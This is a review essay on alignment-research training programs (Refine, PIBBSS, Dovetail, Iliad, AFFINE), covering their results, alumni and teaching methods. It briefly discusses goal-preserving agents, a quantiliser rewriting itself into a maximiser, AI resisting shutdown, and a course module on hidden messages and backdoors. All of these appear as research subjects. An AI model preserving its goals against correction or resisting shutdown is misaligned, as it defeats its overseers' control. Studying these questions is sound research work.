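
In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), published on 24 November, Shimi gave the program 0 out of 5. He was scoring it only on whether it had created conceptual researchers with "their own radically different agendas". His models were Wentworth, Christiano, Hubinger, Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism, and Steve Byrnes, who studies the alignment of brain-like AI. A few weeks after Refine ended, this is where the five participants stood:

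- Two were pursuing their own research bets, which weren't radically different from established approaches.
- One was still working out a research bet.
- One had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, which means helping other people do alignment research.
- One felt the need to learn more before working directly on alignment.

Shimi didn't say which participant was which. He was pleased with much else about the program. Participants had published around 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, some of which he found exciting. In the exit survey, all five said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Shimi expected most or all of them to make relevant contributions to the field.

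He also reported that several alignment researchers thought the participants had a deep understanding of the problem by the end. A footnote in the LessWrong version of *What I Learned Running Refine* adds that some participants were already working in alignment, and that other researchers' feedback was negative. Shimi gave the praise extra weight because people in this field are usually critical. That's reasonable, but it's hard to know how much weight the praise deserves without knowing how many researchers responded each way. Before the program, Byrnes, Kosoy, Hubinger, Wentworth and another researcher, Ramana Kumar, had agreed to each assess the work of at least a few participants. Their individual judgments would have been more informative than Shimi's summary.

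### What Shimi would have changed

Shimi thought he had not designed the program closely enough around its target. He had advertised on websites and in chat groups for effective altruists and the rationalist community around LessWrong, so the applicants were similar in many ways. None of the five participants was British or American, but the adverts were unlikely to attract a linguist or a sociologist. He said every training program he knew of had this problem. Even PIBBSS, which had a more varied group, had trouble with the fields furthest from alignment, such as the social sciences.

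He also wished he had selected more strictly for people who wanted to start conceptual alignment work immediately, could cope with the emotional and material difficulties of independent research, had their own ideas, and could make mistakes and change their minds. Most did well on these traits, but each of the five participants needed to improve on at least one.

These two changes would be hard to combine. A sociologist who has barely thought about AI is less likely to want to work on alignment immediately than someone who has read LessWrong for years. To search more widely and select more strictly, Shimi would have needed far more applicants, or a way to give outsiders time to become interested first.

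His third explanation concerned the teaching. The program had consisted mostly of discussing his two ideas and giving feedback. Shimi now thought participants should have begun with more explicit exercises, a broad tour of current research and a lot of practice at finding holes in models of alignment. One exercise he suggested was building a "treeory of change", a pun on "theory of change", an account of how a piece of work is supposed to achieve its purpose. He believed all the participants eventually came to understand the problem deeply. If they had done so from the start, he would have spent less effort translating their ideas into a form relevant to alignment and could have given them better feedback.

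Shimi's new plan was much closer to what Wentworth was doing at MATS, where trainees spent hours finding flaws in one another's proposals. It also conflicted with the original case for Refine, which called for minimal teaching so that people would keep their unusual ideas, because a tour of current research teaches people the existing frames, and many of the objections they use to find flaws will come from the existing literature.

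The new plan might still produce more original work. Wentworth found that most newcomers start with the same few bad ideas, which suggests that knowing little about the field doesn't make people original. Newcomers may need to learn the standard approaches well before they can deliberately do something else. Shimi's experience with Refine fits this view, but he never ran a cohort under the new plan, so there is nothing to compare Refine with.

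### Was it the right target?

Shimi's more basic doubt was whether anyone should aim to create new researchers at all. He thought solving alignment requires somebody to work out what needs to be done and who would do it best. A program that trains researchers with new agendas leaves those questions to the next generation. He thought such a program could make sense if advanced AI was a long way off, because trained people go on to train others and the benefits compound. It could also make sense for someone with no better idea.

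Shimi's epistemology team was studying why alignment is hard and how to deal with the difficulties, and he knew of nobody else doing so. He also thought he was worse at field-building than most of the field-builders he knew. MATS and other programs were growing, so he preferred to share his ideas with them and spend his time on research.

This is a good argument about what Shimi should do, but it is less relevant to whether someone else should run a program like Refine. It also depends heavily on how promising his own research was, which nobody could know at the time. Conjecture changed direction that month, from an agenda that included epistemology to one centred on AI that imitates human reasoning.

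When a reader asked under *What I Learned Running Refine* whether the program had left a gap for someone to fill, Shimi replied that he had given the MATS organisers material on productive mistakes and a reading list from the history of science, which he expected them to use. He didn't expect MATS to reach people with very different backgrounds, but thought PIBBSS might. He had started Refine partly because non-Americans had no program to attend in person and no program spent much time on conceptual alignment. By November he thought other programs were fixing both problems.

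Another reader asked how many conceptual researchers MATS had produced. Shimi knew of no figures, so it wasn't possible to say whether 0 out of 5 was unusual.

### Does the verdict still stand?

Shimi judged Refine by a much higher standard than the one he had started with. When he announced the program, the goal was for each participant to finish with a research bet that deserved funding and another six months of work. At least two of the five had research bets of their own in November, and a third was working on one. By the original standard, the program may have been a partial success.

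In a later discussion on LessWrong, a commenter who had spoken to Shimi about Refine also thought the verdict a bit harsh. This commenter argued that even a very good program would rarely produce a genuinely new direction, and that its most common success would be a variation on an existing approach. Another commenter suggested asking established researchers whether participants were well on the way to something new. Both thought three months was too short. Wentworth guessed that newcomers usually need about five years to produce plausibly useful work, and MIRI took more than three years to give up on its own research directions. A few weeks after the end of a three-month program was therefore very early to judge it.

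Leake came closest to what Shimi had wanted. In *Orthogonal*, Leake announced a European nonprofit of that name for agent foundations research, where several people intended to work full-time. Its main agenda, QACI, is an attempt to give an AI a mathematically defined goal that would lead to a good world if the AI pursued it. Very roughly, the definition refers to what a particular person would have answered if asked a different question, so nobody has to write down human values directly. Orthogonal also planned to design an AI that could pursue such a goal.

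This agenda is Leake's own, and few alignment researchers were working on anything like it. But Leake wrote that the group largely shared MIRI's view of AI risk and hoped to discuss research with MIRI. Someone who wanted new solutions would probably count this as a success for Refine, but someone who wanted new ways of seeing the problem might not. The announcement predicted significant progress within months to years. An undated forum profile lists Leake as co-founder and head of research, but it doesn't show whether that progress came or whether the group is still active.

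Bricman stayed closer to present-day AI, with a later project to define truth and truth-seeking in ways compatible with current methods. The project is conceptual, but its link to current methods makes it look less like a radical departure by Shimi's standard.

Gietelink Oldenziel has done the most visible field-building. In *Announcing ILIAD*, Ammann and Gietelink Oldenziel (2024) invited people to a conference on theoretical alignment that Wentworth later praised. (Nora Ammann co-founded PIBBSS.) Posts under Gietelink Oldenziel's name also announce two further ILIAD conferences, Iliad's 2026 courses and fellowships, a planned alignment journal, and Timaeus, a research group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to neural networks. He was still posting about Timaeus in October 2026.

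By 2026, a Refine participant was helping to bring many more people into theoretical alignment than Refine could have trained. Shimi's score doesn't reflect this, because he counted only the participants' own agendas. It's less clear how much credit Refine deserves. Some participants were already working in alignment when they arrived, and people as resourceful as those Shimi wanted might well have found similar work without him. The only direct evidence on this is the exit survey, which participants answered before any of these organisations or conferences had been announced.

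## Can PIBBSS turn scientists from other fields into alignment researchers?

PIBBSS has turned a fair number of scientists from other fields into alignment researchers, mainly by choosing people who already know how to do research and teaching them about the alignment problem. Refine looked for resourceful people with unusual ideas, while PIBBSS looks for people whose unusual ideas come from years of training in another discipline. A neuroscientist or evolutionary biologist arrives with ways of thinking from outside alignment, so they are less likely to adopt their mentor's.

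PIBBSS stands for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems. Ammann (2022), in *PIBBSS*, defined its aim as bringing knowledge into AI alignment from fields that study intelligent behaviour in natural systems. The initiative began in 2021. Before starting Refine, Shimi posted the introduction to the PIBBSS fellowship on LessWrong.

### The premise

Brains, ant colonies, markets and legal systems all produce behaviour that looks intelligent, and scientists have studied them for much longer than they have studied advanced AI. The founders thought some of this knowledge would help with alignment, and that people from other fields might notice problems the existing researchers had missed. They wanted a specific reason why a given field should help, and weren't interested in mixing disciplines for its own sake.

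For example, Matthew Lutz, a 2023 fellow, had studied army ants, whose colonies can do things that no single ant can. Lutz looked for abilities that groups of language models might have but a single model might not. But army ants evolved to act together and language models didn't, so research on the ants can help researchers choose experiments but can't predict the results. Wentworth's search for general properties of systems produced by selection has the same weakness.

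### How the fellowship worked in 2022

In the first year, 121 people applied. The organisers gave about 60 of them a work task, interviewed about 40 and accepted 20. About five were philosophers, four came from physics or complex systems, and four from neuroscience or cognitive science. Most of the others were biologists or economists. Six of the 20 knew almost nothing about AI risk, and ten had heard of it but hadn't come across the technical arguments.

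The fellows therefore began with a six-week reading group on AI risk. They then spent 12 weeks on a research project with one of 14 mentors from the alignment field, on a stipend of $3,000 a month. They could work from a shared office in Prague. The organisers held weekly check-ins and invited a speaker about every two weeks.

Fellows also attended two retreats. At the first, near Oxford, they heard introductory lectures on information theory and reinforcement learning, and discussed epistemological vigilance, Shimi's practice of questioning the assumptions behind a method. At the second, near Prague, they presented their work and practised "double crux", in which two people who disagree look for a claim that would change both their minds. One disagreement was about whether representations play a fundamentally different role in human thought than in the behaviour of cells.

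### What came of the first year

The organisers estimated that six to ten of the 20 fellows made interesting progress on promising research. They also thought the fellowship had made a significant difference to 12 fellows, and some had changed jobs or research direction. Ten of the 14 mentors answered a survey. Six of them thought mentoring was a better use of their time than what they would have done otherwise, and two thought it was equally good.

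The results varied with the kind of project. Nine of the 18 projects were about agent foundations, complex systems, or the nature of minds, and about half of these gained momentum. Five others tried to improve the theory behind prosaic alignment by using another science. Mentors were less excited about these five, and the ones that did well were mostly by fellows who already knew some machine learning.

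The organisers explained that agent foundations shares many questions and much of its vocabulary with fields such as decision theory and information theory. A decision theorist only needs some guidance towards the questions that matter for AI, but a biologist who wants to explain how neural networks learn must first decide what in the network corresponds to a gene, an organism or a generation, and there may be no good answer.

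So outsiders seem to find conceptual research easier to enter than prosaic research, even though it has no agreed textbook. But the organisers admitted that this work helps with AI safety only indirectly. In a later discussion, Ammann described seeing people become absorbed in the puzzles of agency without a way to connect them to AI risk. A scientist who keeps working on a familiar question and just adds "alignment" to the title hasn't changed field in any useful sense.

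The organisers thought the main failure was that the fellows produced too little that other people could read. When a reader asked why the organisers' review didn't link to the research it praised, they replied that much of it was unpublished. Some fellows had submitted papers to journals or conferences, some were continuing their projects, and others had worked mainly to inform their mentor's research. A few had not published because of concerns that doing so could be dangerous.

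The organisers partly blamed academic incentives, which led fellows to aim for papers when a forum post would have brought criticism sooner. This is hard to avoid in a program for academics, because fellows who return to a university need papers. Papers also have the advantage that people outside the small LessWrong community can judge them.

The program also didn't teach enough machine learning, and it attracted few legal theorists, political theorists or institutional economists. Fellows with little research experience struggled and needed more structure. The organisers became less willing to take people without graduate-level experience, which suggests the program relied on fellows already having research skills.

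### The second cohort

In 2023, PIBBSS took 18 fellows, who had on average about three more years of research experience than the first group. Most were finishing a doctorate or already had one. The programme had 11 mentors, and a few fellows worked without one. The organisers allowed this only when they were excited about the project and confident that the fellow could work independently. They thought this arrangement had gone well and could partly make up for the shortage of mentors.

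All the fellows now spent the second half of the program together in Prague. They also wrote three reports, at the start, middle and end, setting out their goal, their plan and how the work was supposed to reduce risk. Each report included a "pre-mortem", in which they imagined that the project had failed and asked why. At the end they presented their work at an online symposium, which drew about 170 visitors.

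The organisers thought the reports had increased both the amount and the quality of legible output. They listed only one of the 18 fellows as submitting no written work. They also believed that the program had led more fellows to move into AI risk research than in 2022, but the later group was more experienced, so the new structure may not be the only reason.

One mentor said that meetings mostly consisted of hearing what the fellow had found that week, encouraging them to continue, and offering resources and introductions. Another said they received pages of useful mathematics and philosophy every week while giving very little guidance. These comments suggest that the fellows needed someone who knew the alignment problem and could tell them what was relevant, but didn't need to learn how to have an idea or test it, which Wentworth had designed most of his exercises to teach.

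One fellow reported learning that methods from computational neuroscience can't simply be applied directly to artificial networks, and that some might not be useful there at all.

### Three projects on agents and concepts

Martín Soto worked on updateless decision theory and gave a talk at the *PIBBSS Summer Symposium 2023* on constructing a version of it that covers uncertainty about logic. The thought experiment "counterfactual mugging" shows what the theory is for. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $100 and gives you nothing in return. If it lands tails, the predictor pays you $1,000, but only if you would have paid the $100 on heads.

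Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000, or $450 on average, while a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But once you have seen heads, paying loses you $100. Someone who takes the result into account will refuse, and so will do worse on average than someone who sticks to the policy that looked best before the toss. An agent that sticks to its earlier policy is called updateless.

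Soto's project extended this to mathematical facts. Suppose the predictor uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin, with even for heads and odd for tails. An agent that doesn't know the digit has the same reason as before to adopt a policy of paying. But it could calculate the digit, and if it lets its choice depend on the result, it gives up the $450. Refusing to use anything it could calculate would avoid this but make it incompetent, because knowing more mathematics helps with nearly everything else it might want to do.

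Soto listed the properties a good decision procedure should have, looked for an algorithm with all of them, and tried to work out which properties were incompatible. Soto and Abram Demski, who was then at MIRI, built on logical induction, MIRI's 2016 method for assigning probabilities to unproved statements. Their algorithm had many of the desired properties but lacked some important ones.

Soto came to think that no algorithm could avoid the trade-off between learning and commitment. Soto's later essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* applies this to bargaining. In the game of Chicken, two players can each insist or give way, and if both insist, the result is terrible for them. A player who waits to see what the other does, and gives way if necessary, makes it safe for the other to insist. Each player therefore has a reason to commit to insisting before learning anything about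 the other, and if both do this, they get the worst result.

Yudkowsky objected that a rational updateless agent should never need to avoid information. It can learn anything, because it responds to each new fact as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said the past self still has to decide which facts should affect which actions. Agents that start with different beliefs will decide this differently, and their commitments may clash. The site's editors featured the essay, although the editor who announced this thought the essay slightly mischaracterised the theory.

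One reader found Soto's report on the project extremely helpful, but was so put off by the complications that they preferred an agent that always uses the results of its own calculations. Soto replied that some other agents might not accept that rule and might try to gain by breaking it. Daniel Herrmann, a philosopher and 2022 PIBBSS fellow, favours agents that update on everything.

The project is a good example of agent foundations research. It produced an incomplete algorithm, an argument that some of its gaps are unavoidable, and a disagreement among informed people about how much those gaps matter. It's a weaker example of the PIBBSS premise, since Soto drew more on MIRI's ideas than on any natural science.

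Cecilia Wood asked which agents would keep their way of making decisions if they could rewrite it. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that a sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals. His argument works best for agents that always pick the option with the highest expected utility, which is the standard model of rationality from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Wood asked whether less aggressive agents would also leave their decision-making unchanged.

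One such agent is a quantiliser. It chooses at random from, say, the best tenth of its options, because the option with the very highest score may exploit a mistake in the scoring. Suppose one of its 1,000 options is to rewrite itself as an ordinary maximiser. This option is likely to score well, since a maximiser would do better by the same measure. If it is among the best 100, the quantiliser has a 1% chance of choosing it. If the quantiliser faces the same choice 100 times, the chance that it rewrites itself and loses its caution is about 63%.

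An unnamed mentor, almost certainly Wood's, described two theorems from the work. Both are about reflective stability, which means that an agent wouldn't choose to change how it makes decisions. The first shows that a weak form of reflective stability is equivalent to dynamic consistency, which roughly means that the agent never makes a plan it will later refuse to carry out. The second gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a stronger form. Reflective stability matters in counterfactual mugging because, before the toss, an agent that would refuse to pay has a reason to rewrite itself as one that would pay.

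Aysja Johnson's project, which bears on Wentworth's question of why different minds share concepts, drew more directly on biology. Johnson argued that some concepts take less energy to use, measured for instance in ATP, the molecule that powers cells, and so organisms will tend to favour them. If so, this could help explain why animals share concepts. It's less clear that the argument applies to AI, because a standard neural network of a given size uses about the same energy whatever concepts it has learned.

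### The letter to MATS

PIBBSS brings scientists into alignment. Around the time of the second cohort, a software engineer proposed the reverse in *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers*, which called for teaching more established science and philosophy to people already in the field. The engineer complained that much of the research on LessWrong rested on intuitions when it should have started from scientific theories, so researchers couldn't build on one another's work.

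The letter mainly argued that a few months at MATS is too short to pick up good scientific method from a supervisor by "osmosis", as university students do over several years. Even at university this is unreliable, because it depends on how good the supervisor's own method is. The engineer therefore thought MATS should teach the philosophy of science directly, in seminars. In the previous round's list, the engineer had found only two seminars that touched on research method or strategy: a debate about interpretability (the study of what happens inside neural networks) and a session on technical writing.

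The engineer also thought that people who wanted to do theoretical work spent too much time on machine-learning courses and should study cognitive science. One commenter strongly disagreed, arguing that engineering teaches people to think concretely about complex systems, and that programmers can run experiments so quickly that it is harder for them to stay wrong. The commenter also thought machine-learning theory was useful for reasoning about minds.

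A MATS director replied that the program already did much of what was requested in the letter. It aimed to develop breadth, depth and originality, and had recently run several workshops on research strategy. Staff independent of the mentors also gave trainees individual advice on strategy. The engineer was pleased and said none of this had been visible from outside. Another commenter thought the letter should have gone to the mentors, who had the final say over parts of the training.

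They also disagreed about whether new approaches were needed. Unlike Shimi, the engineer thought five to seven conceptual approaches, or even fewer, would be enough, and that most effort should go into developing the existing ones. The MATS director thought there was some chance that radically new approaches would be necessary. The engineer wanted MATS to invite philosophers of mind such as Thomas Metzinger and Andy Clark. The director thought they could give interesting seminars, but worried about encouraging trainees to think of AI as humanlike.

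PIBBSS offers some evidence on this argument because its fellows already had the scientific training that the engineer wanted MATS trainees to get. In 2022, that training was enough for many of them to do well in agent foundations and related areas, but their lack of a machine learning background held them back in prosaic alignment. The engineer's advice may therefore be sound for theorists, but it would be bad for someone who wants to explain how neural networks behave.

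### Affiliates and a change of direction

Three months is a short time for a scientist to develop a new line of research, so in January 2024 PIBBSS began to support a few people for longer. By April it had five in-house affiliates, according to *PIBBSS is hiring in a variety of roles*. The organisers had also started to choose, test and develop specific research bets themselves, after previously leaving most of this to fellows and mentors. Choosing bets makes it easier to give people good technical support, but it also brings back the inherited assumptions that Shimi disliked in apprenticeship.

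The affiliate program soon produced the best evidence for PIBBSS's premise. Computational mechanics, a theory from physics, describes how to predict a process whose true state is hidden. An ideal predictor assigns a probability to each possible hidden state and revises these probabilities after every observation. Adam Shai and colleagues found that the internal activity of transformers, the networks behind today's language models, represents the geometric pattern these probabilities form. In *PIBBSS Affiliate Program funding*, a request for donations on Manifund, PIBBSS called the team's report the most upvoted research post of 2024 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

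PIBBSS affiliates went on to found an AI safety organisation that applies computational mechanics to interpretability. PIBBSS hoped to repeat this outcome, according to the announcement *Call for Collaboration*, which invited physicists to apply renormalisation to AI safety. Renormalisation is a method for describing a system on a larger scale by averaging out its small details.

The fellowship was changing too. *Retrospective*, the organisers' review of the 2024 program, lists 12 fellows, who spent three months in a London office shared with other AI safety researchers. By a rough count, eight of the 12 projects were about language models or how neural networks learn, compared with six of 18 the year before. Six of the eight mentors who rated the outcome gave it at least seven out of ten.

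Matthew Clarke, for instance, came from biomedical research and studied sparse autoencoders, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features. Clarke found that, inconveniently, some features occur together much more often than they would if they were independent. One mentor described a project from that year as "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp", meaning better than most work on the detailed mechanisms inside networks. People can give this sort of praise in an established field because they have many similar papers to compare the paper with.

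Conceptual work continued on a smaller scale. Magdalena Wache wrote a full mathematical treatment of a theory of how causes at one level of description relate to causes at another. Mateusz Bagiński examined the basic concepts people use to talk about minds and agency. The organisers planned to balance technical and theoretical topics better in 2025.

MATS's Ryan Kidd, who gave PIBBSS $25,000, still saw it as mainly a home for basic research. Kidd wrote in *Why I funded PIBBSS* that some of this work was unlikely to succeed but might be critical if alignment proved unusually hard or if there was more time than expected. Kidd estimated that about half of MATS's technical research was also basic, but that estimate included interpretability. PIBBSS could therefore move far from conceptual alignment and still be a home for basic research in Kidd's sense.

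### Where the alumni went

PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, says that 73 alumni have taken positions in government, AI safety labs and universities. Jan Kirchner moved from neuroscience to alignment research at Anthropic. Agustín Martinez Suñé had a doctorate in computer science and became a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford after a fellowship project on safety guarantees for AI agents. Another former fellow helped found AFFINE.

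Some alumni added AI safety to an existing career. Herrmann is now a philosophy professor and says the fellowship showed him how to connect academic philosophy with AI safety. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, used the 2023 fellowship to write a paper on making AI developers liable for the risks they create, including risks too large for anyone to insure. Weil says the program gave him his start in AI safety, which is a clear change of direction, though towards governance rather than alignment research.

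The figure of 73 doesn't show how many of these people now do alignment research, let alone conceptual research. A biologist who returned to a university would count the same as Kirchner. The individual careers are better evidence, and they show that the program can change what an established scientist works on. But PIBBSS chose which careers to feature, and several of these people might have entered such a fast-growing field without the program.

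### PIBBSS in 2026

By early 2026 the organisation had renamed itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, but the fellowship is still called PIBBSS. By then it had added a track on cooperative AI, listed on the AI Alignment Forum's *PIBBSS* page for 2025, which covers how AI systems can work with one another and with people. The 2026 summer fellowship ran in London and offered $4,000 a month plus help with housing.

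Another cohort of about 20 is due to work in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027, in the first PIBBSS fellowship in the southern hemisphere. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* describes a similar program held in the city earlier in 2026. AI Safety South Africa led that program, with PrincInt as a partner, and based it on the PIBBSS method.

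PrincInt's own research has moved towards interpretability. In March 2026 it was hiring engineers and scientists for a division called Ambitious Mech Interp, which was hurrying to finish papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. PrincInt also offered two-year research posts at the Fields Institute in Toronto on the mathematics of interpretability, and an applied mathematics residency with Iliad. Its *Affiliate Program* was not actively enrolling new people, which left scientists with fewer ways to pursue their own ideas for more than three months.

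The change makes sense for a program that had trouble producing legible output. Physicists and mathematicians can test their ideas on real networks, get results within months and publish them where other scientists will read them. The change also addresses the weakness in machine learning that the organisers noticed in 2022. But fewer people may work on questions like Soto's and Wood's, which came from the part of the program where outsiders had found it easiest to contribute.

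The fellowship itself has stayed broader. For summer 2026, Vanessa Kosoy offered to mentor fellows on the learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical approach to alignment that includes infra-Bayesianism, and said that exceptional fellows might get a further paid fellowship. The Cape Town program invited applications from ecologists, linguists and political theorists as well as mathematicians, and applicants didn't need a project in mind. The organisers help them develop one during the interviews and match them with a mentor. How much conceptual work the cohort does will therefore depend largely on which mentors are available.

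## Can a taught course or peer teaching replace the mentor?

A taught course can replace a mentor for much of the mathematics, and students can explain a lot to one another. But the two programs that tried this in 2026 still wanted mentors for the next stage. Iliad wrote a month-long course and offers a mentored fellowship afterwards. AFFINE brought thirty people to a chateau near Prague to teach one another, and its organisers now want to give participants individual mentors too.

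### One mentor, four fellows

Dovetail, the agent foundations group, still trains people by apprenticeship. For its first fellowship, in the winter of 2024–25, one researcher took on three of 14 applicants and a fourth person from an earlier project. Dovetail reported that the fellows spent most of the first three months getting up to speed. They published four explanations of existing research, two posts with small original results and two with informal ideas. They wrote no papers because the mentor didn't think any of their results deserved one.

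The mentor let the fellows choose what interested them, and then couldn't keep up with the mathematics in the four separate projects that resulted. The mentor also admitted to producing no result in three years of research. Since established researchers have so little time, an apprentice in this field may well have a teacher only a few years ahead.

Dovetail (2025) had two mentors for about four to six people in its next round, with meetings two to five times a week. The fellowship lasted ten weeks, and some people could stay for a year. One suggested project started from a proof that an agent able to achieve every goal in a certain set must contain a model of its whole environment. The fellow would look for a more plausible set of goals that gives the same result. Santiago Cifuentes, a Dovetail fellow since November 2025, has been extending results of this kind. Dovetail's *Research Fellowship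 (2026)* again offered ten weeks with one-to-one mentoring.

By 2025 the mentors thought new fellows needed about six weeks to see how the concepts related to the research problems. Much of what fellows learn in those weeks is the same for everyone, so someone could write it down once and teach it to a class.

### Twenty days, twenty subjects

Iliad ran a taught course, the Iliad Intensive, for people with a strong background in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. The first cohort met in London for four weeks in April 2026, from 10am to 6pm on weekdays, with about 6.5 hours a day for learning. Each day had its own module.

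| Cluster | Days | What students studied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment | 3 | What the problem is, how AI companies currently approach it, and who works on what |
| Learning | 5 | Why neural networks learn as well as they do, and which training examples cause which behaviour |
| Interpretability | 4 | Practical machine learning, the mechanisms inside networks, and whether different minds form the same concepts |
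| Agency | 5 | Reinforcement learning, idealised agents, agent foundations, learning goals from human feedback, and world models |
| Safety guarantees and their limits | 3 | Debate between AIs, hidden messages and backdoors, and proofs about what a network will do |

Students attended lectures, read papers, held discussions, and did mathematical and programming exercises alone or in pairs. About 20 people contributed to the materials, mostly on subjects they knew well. An expert who prepares one day of the course can teach a whole class for several hours, and the next class can use the same notes. A MATS mentor in 2022 spent one or two hours a week with trainees and had to start again with each group.

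Sixteen of 40 applicants took part in Iliad's April programme. One reader had taken university calculus and probability, and had taught themselves linear algebra and real analysis. An organiser replied that this background would probably have been enough for April, though competition might increase. So Iliad wasn't choosing only people who were already close to doing research.

### An exercise with a right answer

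The day on reinforcement learning shows what a course of this kind can do well. Students could either program the standard algorithms or prove results about them. One proof task was to derive an exact solution to the Bellman equation, which says how good each situation is for an agent that follows a fixed policy. The value of a situation is the reward the agent gets now plus the average value of the next situation, discounted because later rewards count for less.

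Suppose a machine earns $10 a day while it works and nothing while it is broken. A working machine has a 10% chance of breaking each day, and a broken one has a 50% chance of being repaired. Each day's delay reduces the value of money by 10%. If W is the value of a working machine and B that of a broken one, then:

- W = 10 + 0.9 × (0.9W + 0.1B)
- B = 0 + 0.9 × (0.5W + 0.5B)

Solving these two equations gives W ≈ 85.9 and B ≈ 70.3. The same method works for any finite number of situations. If r is the list of rewards, P is the table of chances of moving between situations, and γ is the discount, the equation becomes V = r + γPV. Its solution is V = (I − γP)⁻¹r, where I is the identity matrix. The inverse always exists because γ is less than 1.

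The owner can now check whether another policy is better. Suppose a faster repair service costs $3 for each day the machine is broken and raises the chance of repair to 90%. With the values above, using it for one day is worth −3 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 85.9 + 0.1 × 70.3), or about 72.9, which is more than 70.3. So the owner switches and solves the equations again, getting W = 88.3 and B = 75.3. Going back to the slow service for a day would now be worth only 73.6, so the owner has found the best policy. This procedure is called policy iteration, and the students also proved that it always finds the best policy and how fast it does so.

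Nobody needs a mentor's judgement to check any of this. It is also standard university material. In *4. Exercise Sheet*, Döring, Schmidt and Wille (2026) ask their students at Mannheim to write the Bellman equation in the same matrix form.

The exercise assumes that somebody has written down the right rewards. In another module of the course, students show that an AI can instead learn the right goal from people's choices between pairs of outcomes, if people choose in a particular, idealised way, making fewer mistakes as the difference between the outcomes grows. They then discuss how real people depart from this, for example when a task is too complicated for them to evaluate.

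### An argument with a gap

Agent foundations also got one day. Students covered coherence arguments, Löb's theorem and the difficulty it creates for an agent trying to prove its successor trustworthy, logical induction, updateless decision theory, and the thermodynamics of optimisation. In a day, a student can do little more than learn what the questions are. Martín Soto, by comparison, spent a three-month PIBBSS fellowship on a single question about updateless decision theory.

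Iliad published the course materials in May, and readers soon disputed a passage on coherence. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If it starts with A, someone can charge it a cent to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. The agent then has A again but has lost three cents. According to the materials, any agent that reliably avoids such losses must behave as if it had consistent preferences that a utility function can represent.

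A commenter who had written a post against this inference was surprised to find it there. The inference fails when someone can't rank two options. A person might be unable to choose between a job in Paris and a job in Rome, and still be unable to choose when the Paris job pays $1,000 more. No utility function fits this person, because if Rome were exactly as good as the ordinary Paris job, the better-paid Paris job would have to be better than Rome. The person could lose out by swapping the better-paid Paris job for Rome and then Rome for the ordinary Paris job. But they can avoid this loss, without having a utility function, by refusing any option that is worse than one they have already given up.

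This matters for safety because some researchers hope to build AI that has no preference about when people shut it down, and so no reason to resist. Another commenter agreed that the objection was true and important, but thought people find the argument convincing because many real tasks, such as making a profit, involve ranking every outcome. The commenter wanted to see how an agent with gaps in its preferences would do such tasks well.

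Students had the means to find the gap themselves, because the previous day's module covered what follows when each assumption behind utility theory is dropped. But they started a new subject every morning and had little time to go back. Someone who learns the claim from the notes adopts it just as an apprentice adopts a mentor's view. Here, though, the claim was public, so a critic could answer it within weeks.

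### The mentor comes second

According to Iliad's own review of April, participants liked the course and recommended it to others, but the quality of the teaching varied and some participants doubted the choice of topics. Other teachers have already used the course materials. Dovetail put them on the reading list for its newest fellowship, where people apparently liked them a lot. The Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a University of Toronto graduate course that began in September 2026, lists them first among its suggested readings.

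Iliad's *Announcing*, the first notice of the course, shows that Iliad never meant it to replace mentors entirely. The organisers had run a pilot residency with PIBBSS, then split it into a taught part, the Intensive, and a mentored part, the Iliad Fellowship. Students who do very well in the Intensive can go on to the Fellowship, which is three months of individual research with a mentor. If the course covers most of what takes Dovetail's fellows six weeks, mentors can spend nearly all their time on research.

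The programs grew quickly. Iliad later added a three-week version of the course in Berkeley in August, straight after the ILIAD conference (*Announcing*, 2026). Further Intensives followed in September, October and November, and a new Fellowship cohort was due to run from 7 September to 4 December. Iliad then opened three more Fellowship cohorts, starting in October, November and December, because "timelines are short" and it had enough good applicants (Iliad, 2026). The last is due to finish in March 2027.

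A course can grow this fast because one set of notes serves any number of classes, but the Fellowship can't, because every fellow needs some of a mentor's time and the four cohorts overlap. If Iliad can't find enough good mentors, the course will have delayed the mentor shortage from the first month to the second.

Iliad selects people for the autumn programs by their estimated mathematical strength. That makes sense for the course, but mathematical strength is weaker evidence of whether someone can choose a good problem. Trainees in the Fellowship also have to choose good problems, usually with only a mentor's taste to guide them.

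### Thirty people teach one another

AFFINE's organisers thought that newcomers to existing programs have to adopt somebody else's frame to produce anything in time, because funders reward legible output and most programs last only a few months. They wanted to give people a month to look for new frames. In *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), they predicted that participants would very likely produce no promising research, and said this would be acceptable if participants came to understand the problem deeply.

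A private funder paid for the seminar, which the organisers had estimated would cost about $180,000. It ran from 28 April to 28 May 2026, was free to attend, and required no knowledge of AI safety. Bagiński and Roberts also offered remote places in *Applications open for the Online wing of the AFFINE Superintelligence Alignment Seminar* because so many people had applied.

The teaching was organised through an app. The organisers listed topics that might matter for aligning superintelligence and collected readings on them. Participants would pick a topic, read about it and discuss it until they understood why people cared about it, then mark themselves in the app as willing to explain it. Anyone else could then book a session with them. A typical week also included four days with talks and workshops, and two other days with events run by participants.

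The organisers thought that teaching forces people to rebuild an idea for themselves. This is plausible, and peer teaching resembles Wentworth's exercises in which a partner keeps asking for examples. But participants themselves decided when they were ready to teach. Two people who have just learned a subject can easily agree on a mistake, and in a field without a textbook they may have no way to find out.

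AFFINE had some protection against this because it still used experts. The organisers objected to the usual mentor relationship because good mentors are scarce and because they thought it discourages independence. Yet they thanked 19 mentors by name, including Abram Demski, Vanessa Kosoy, Richard Ngo and Jan Kulveit. Some came briefly or spoke remotely, but there were still about two mentors for every three participants. That ratio would be hard to repeat several times a year, so the seminar doesn't show that peer teaching would work where experts are scarce.

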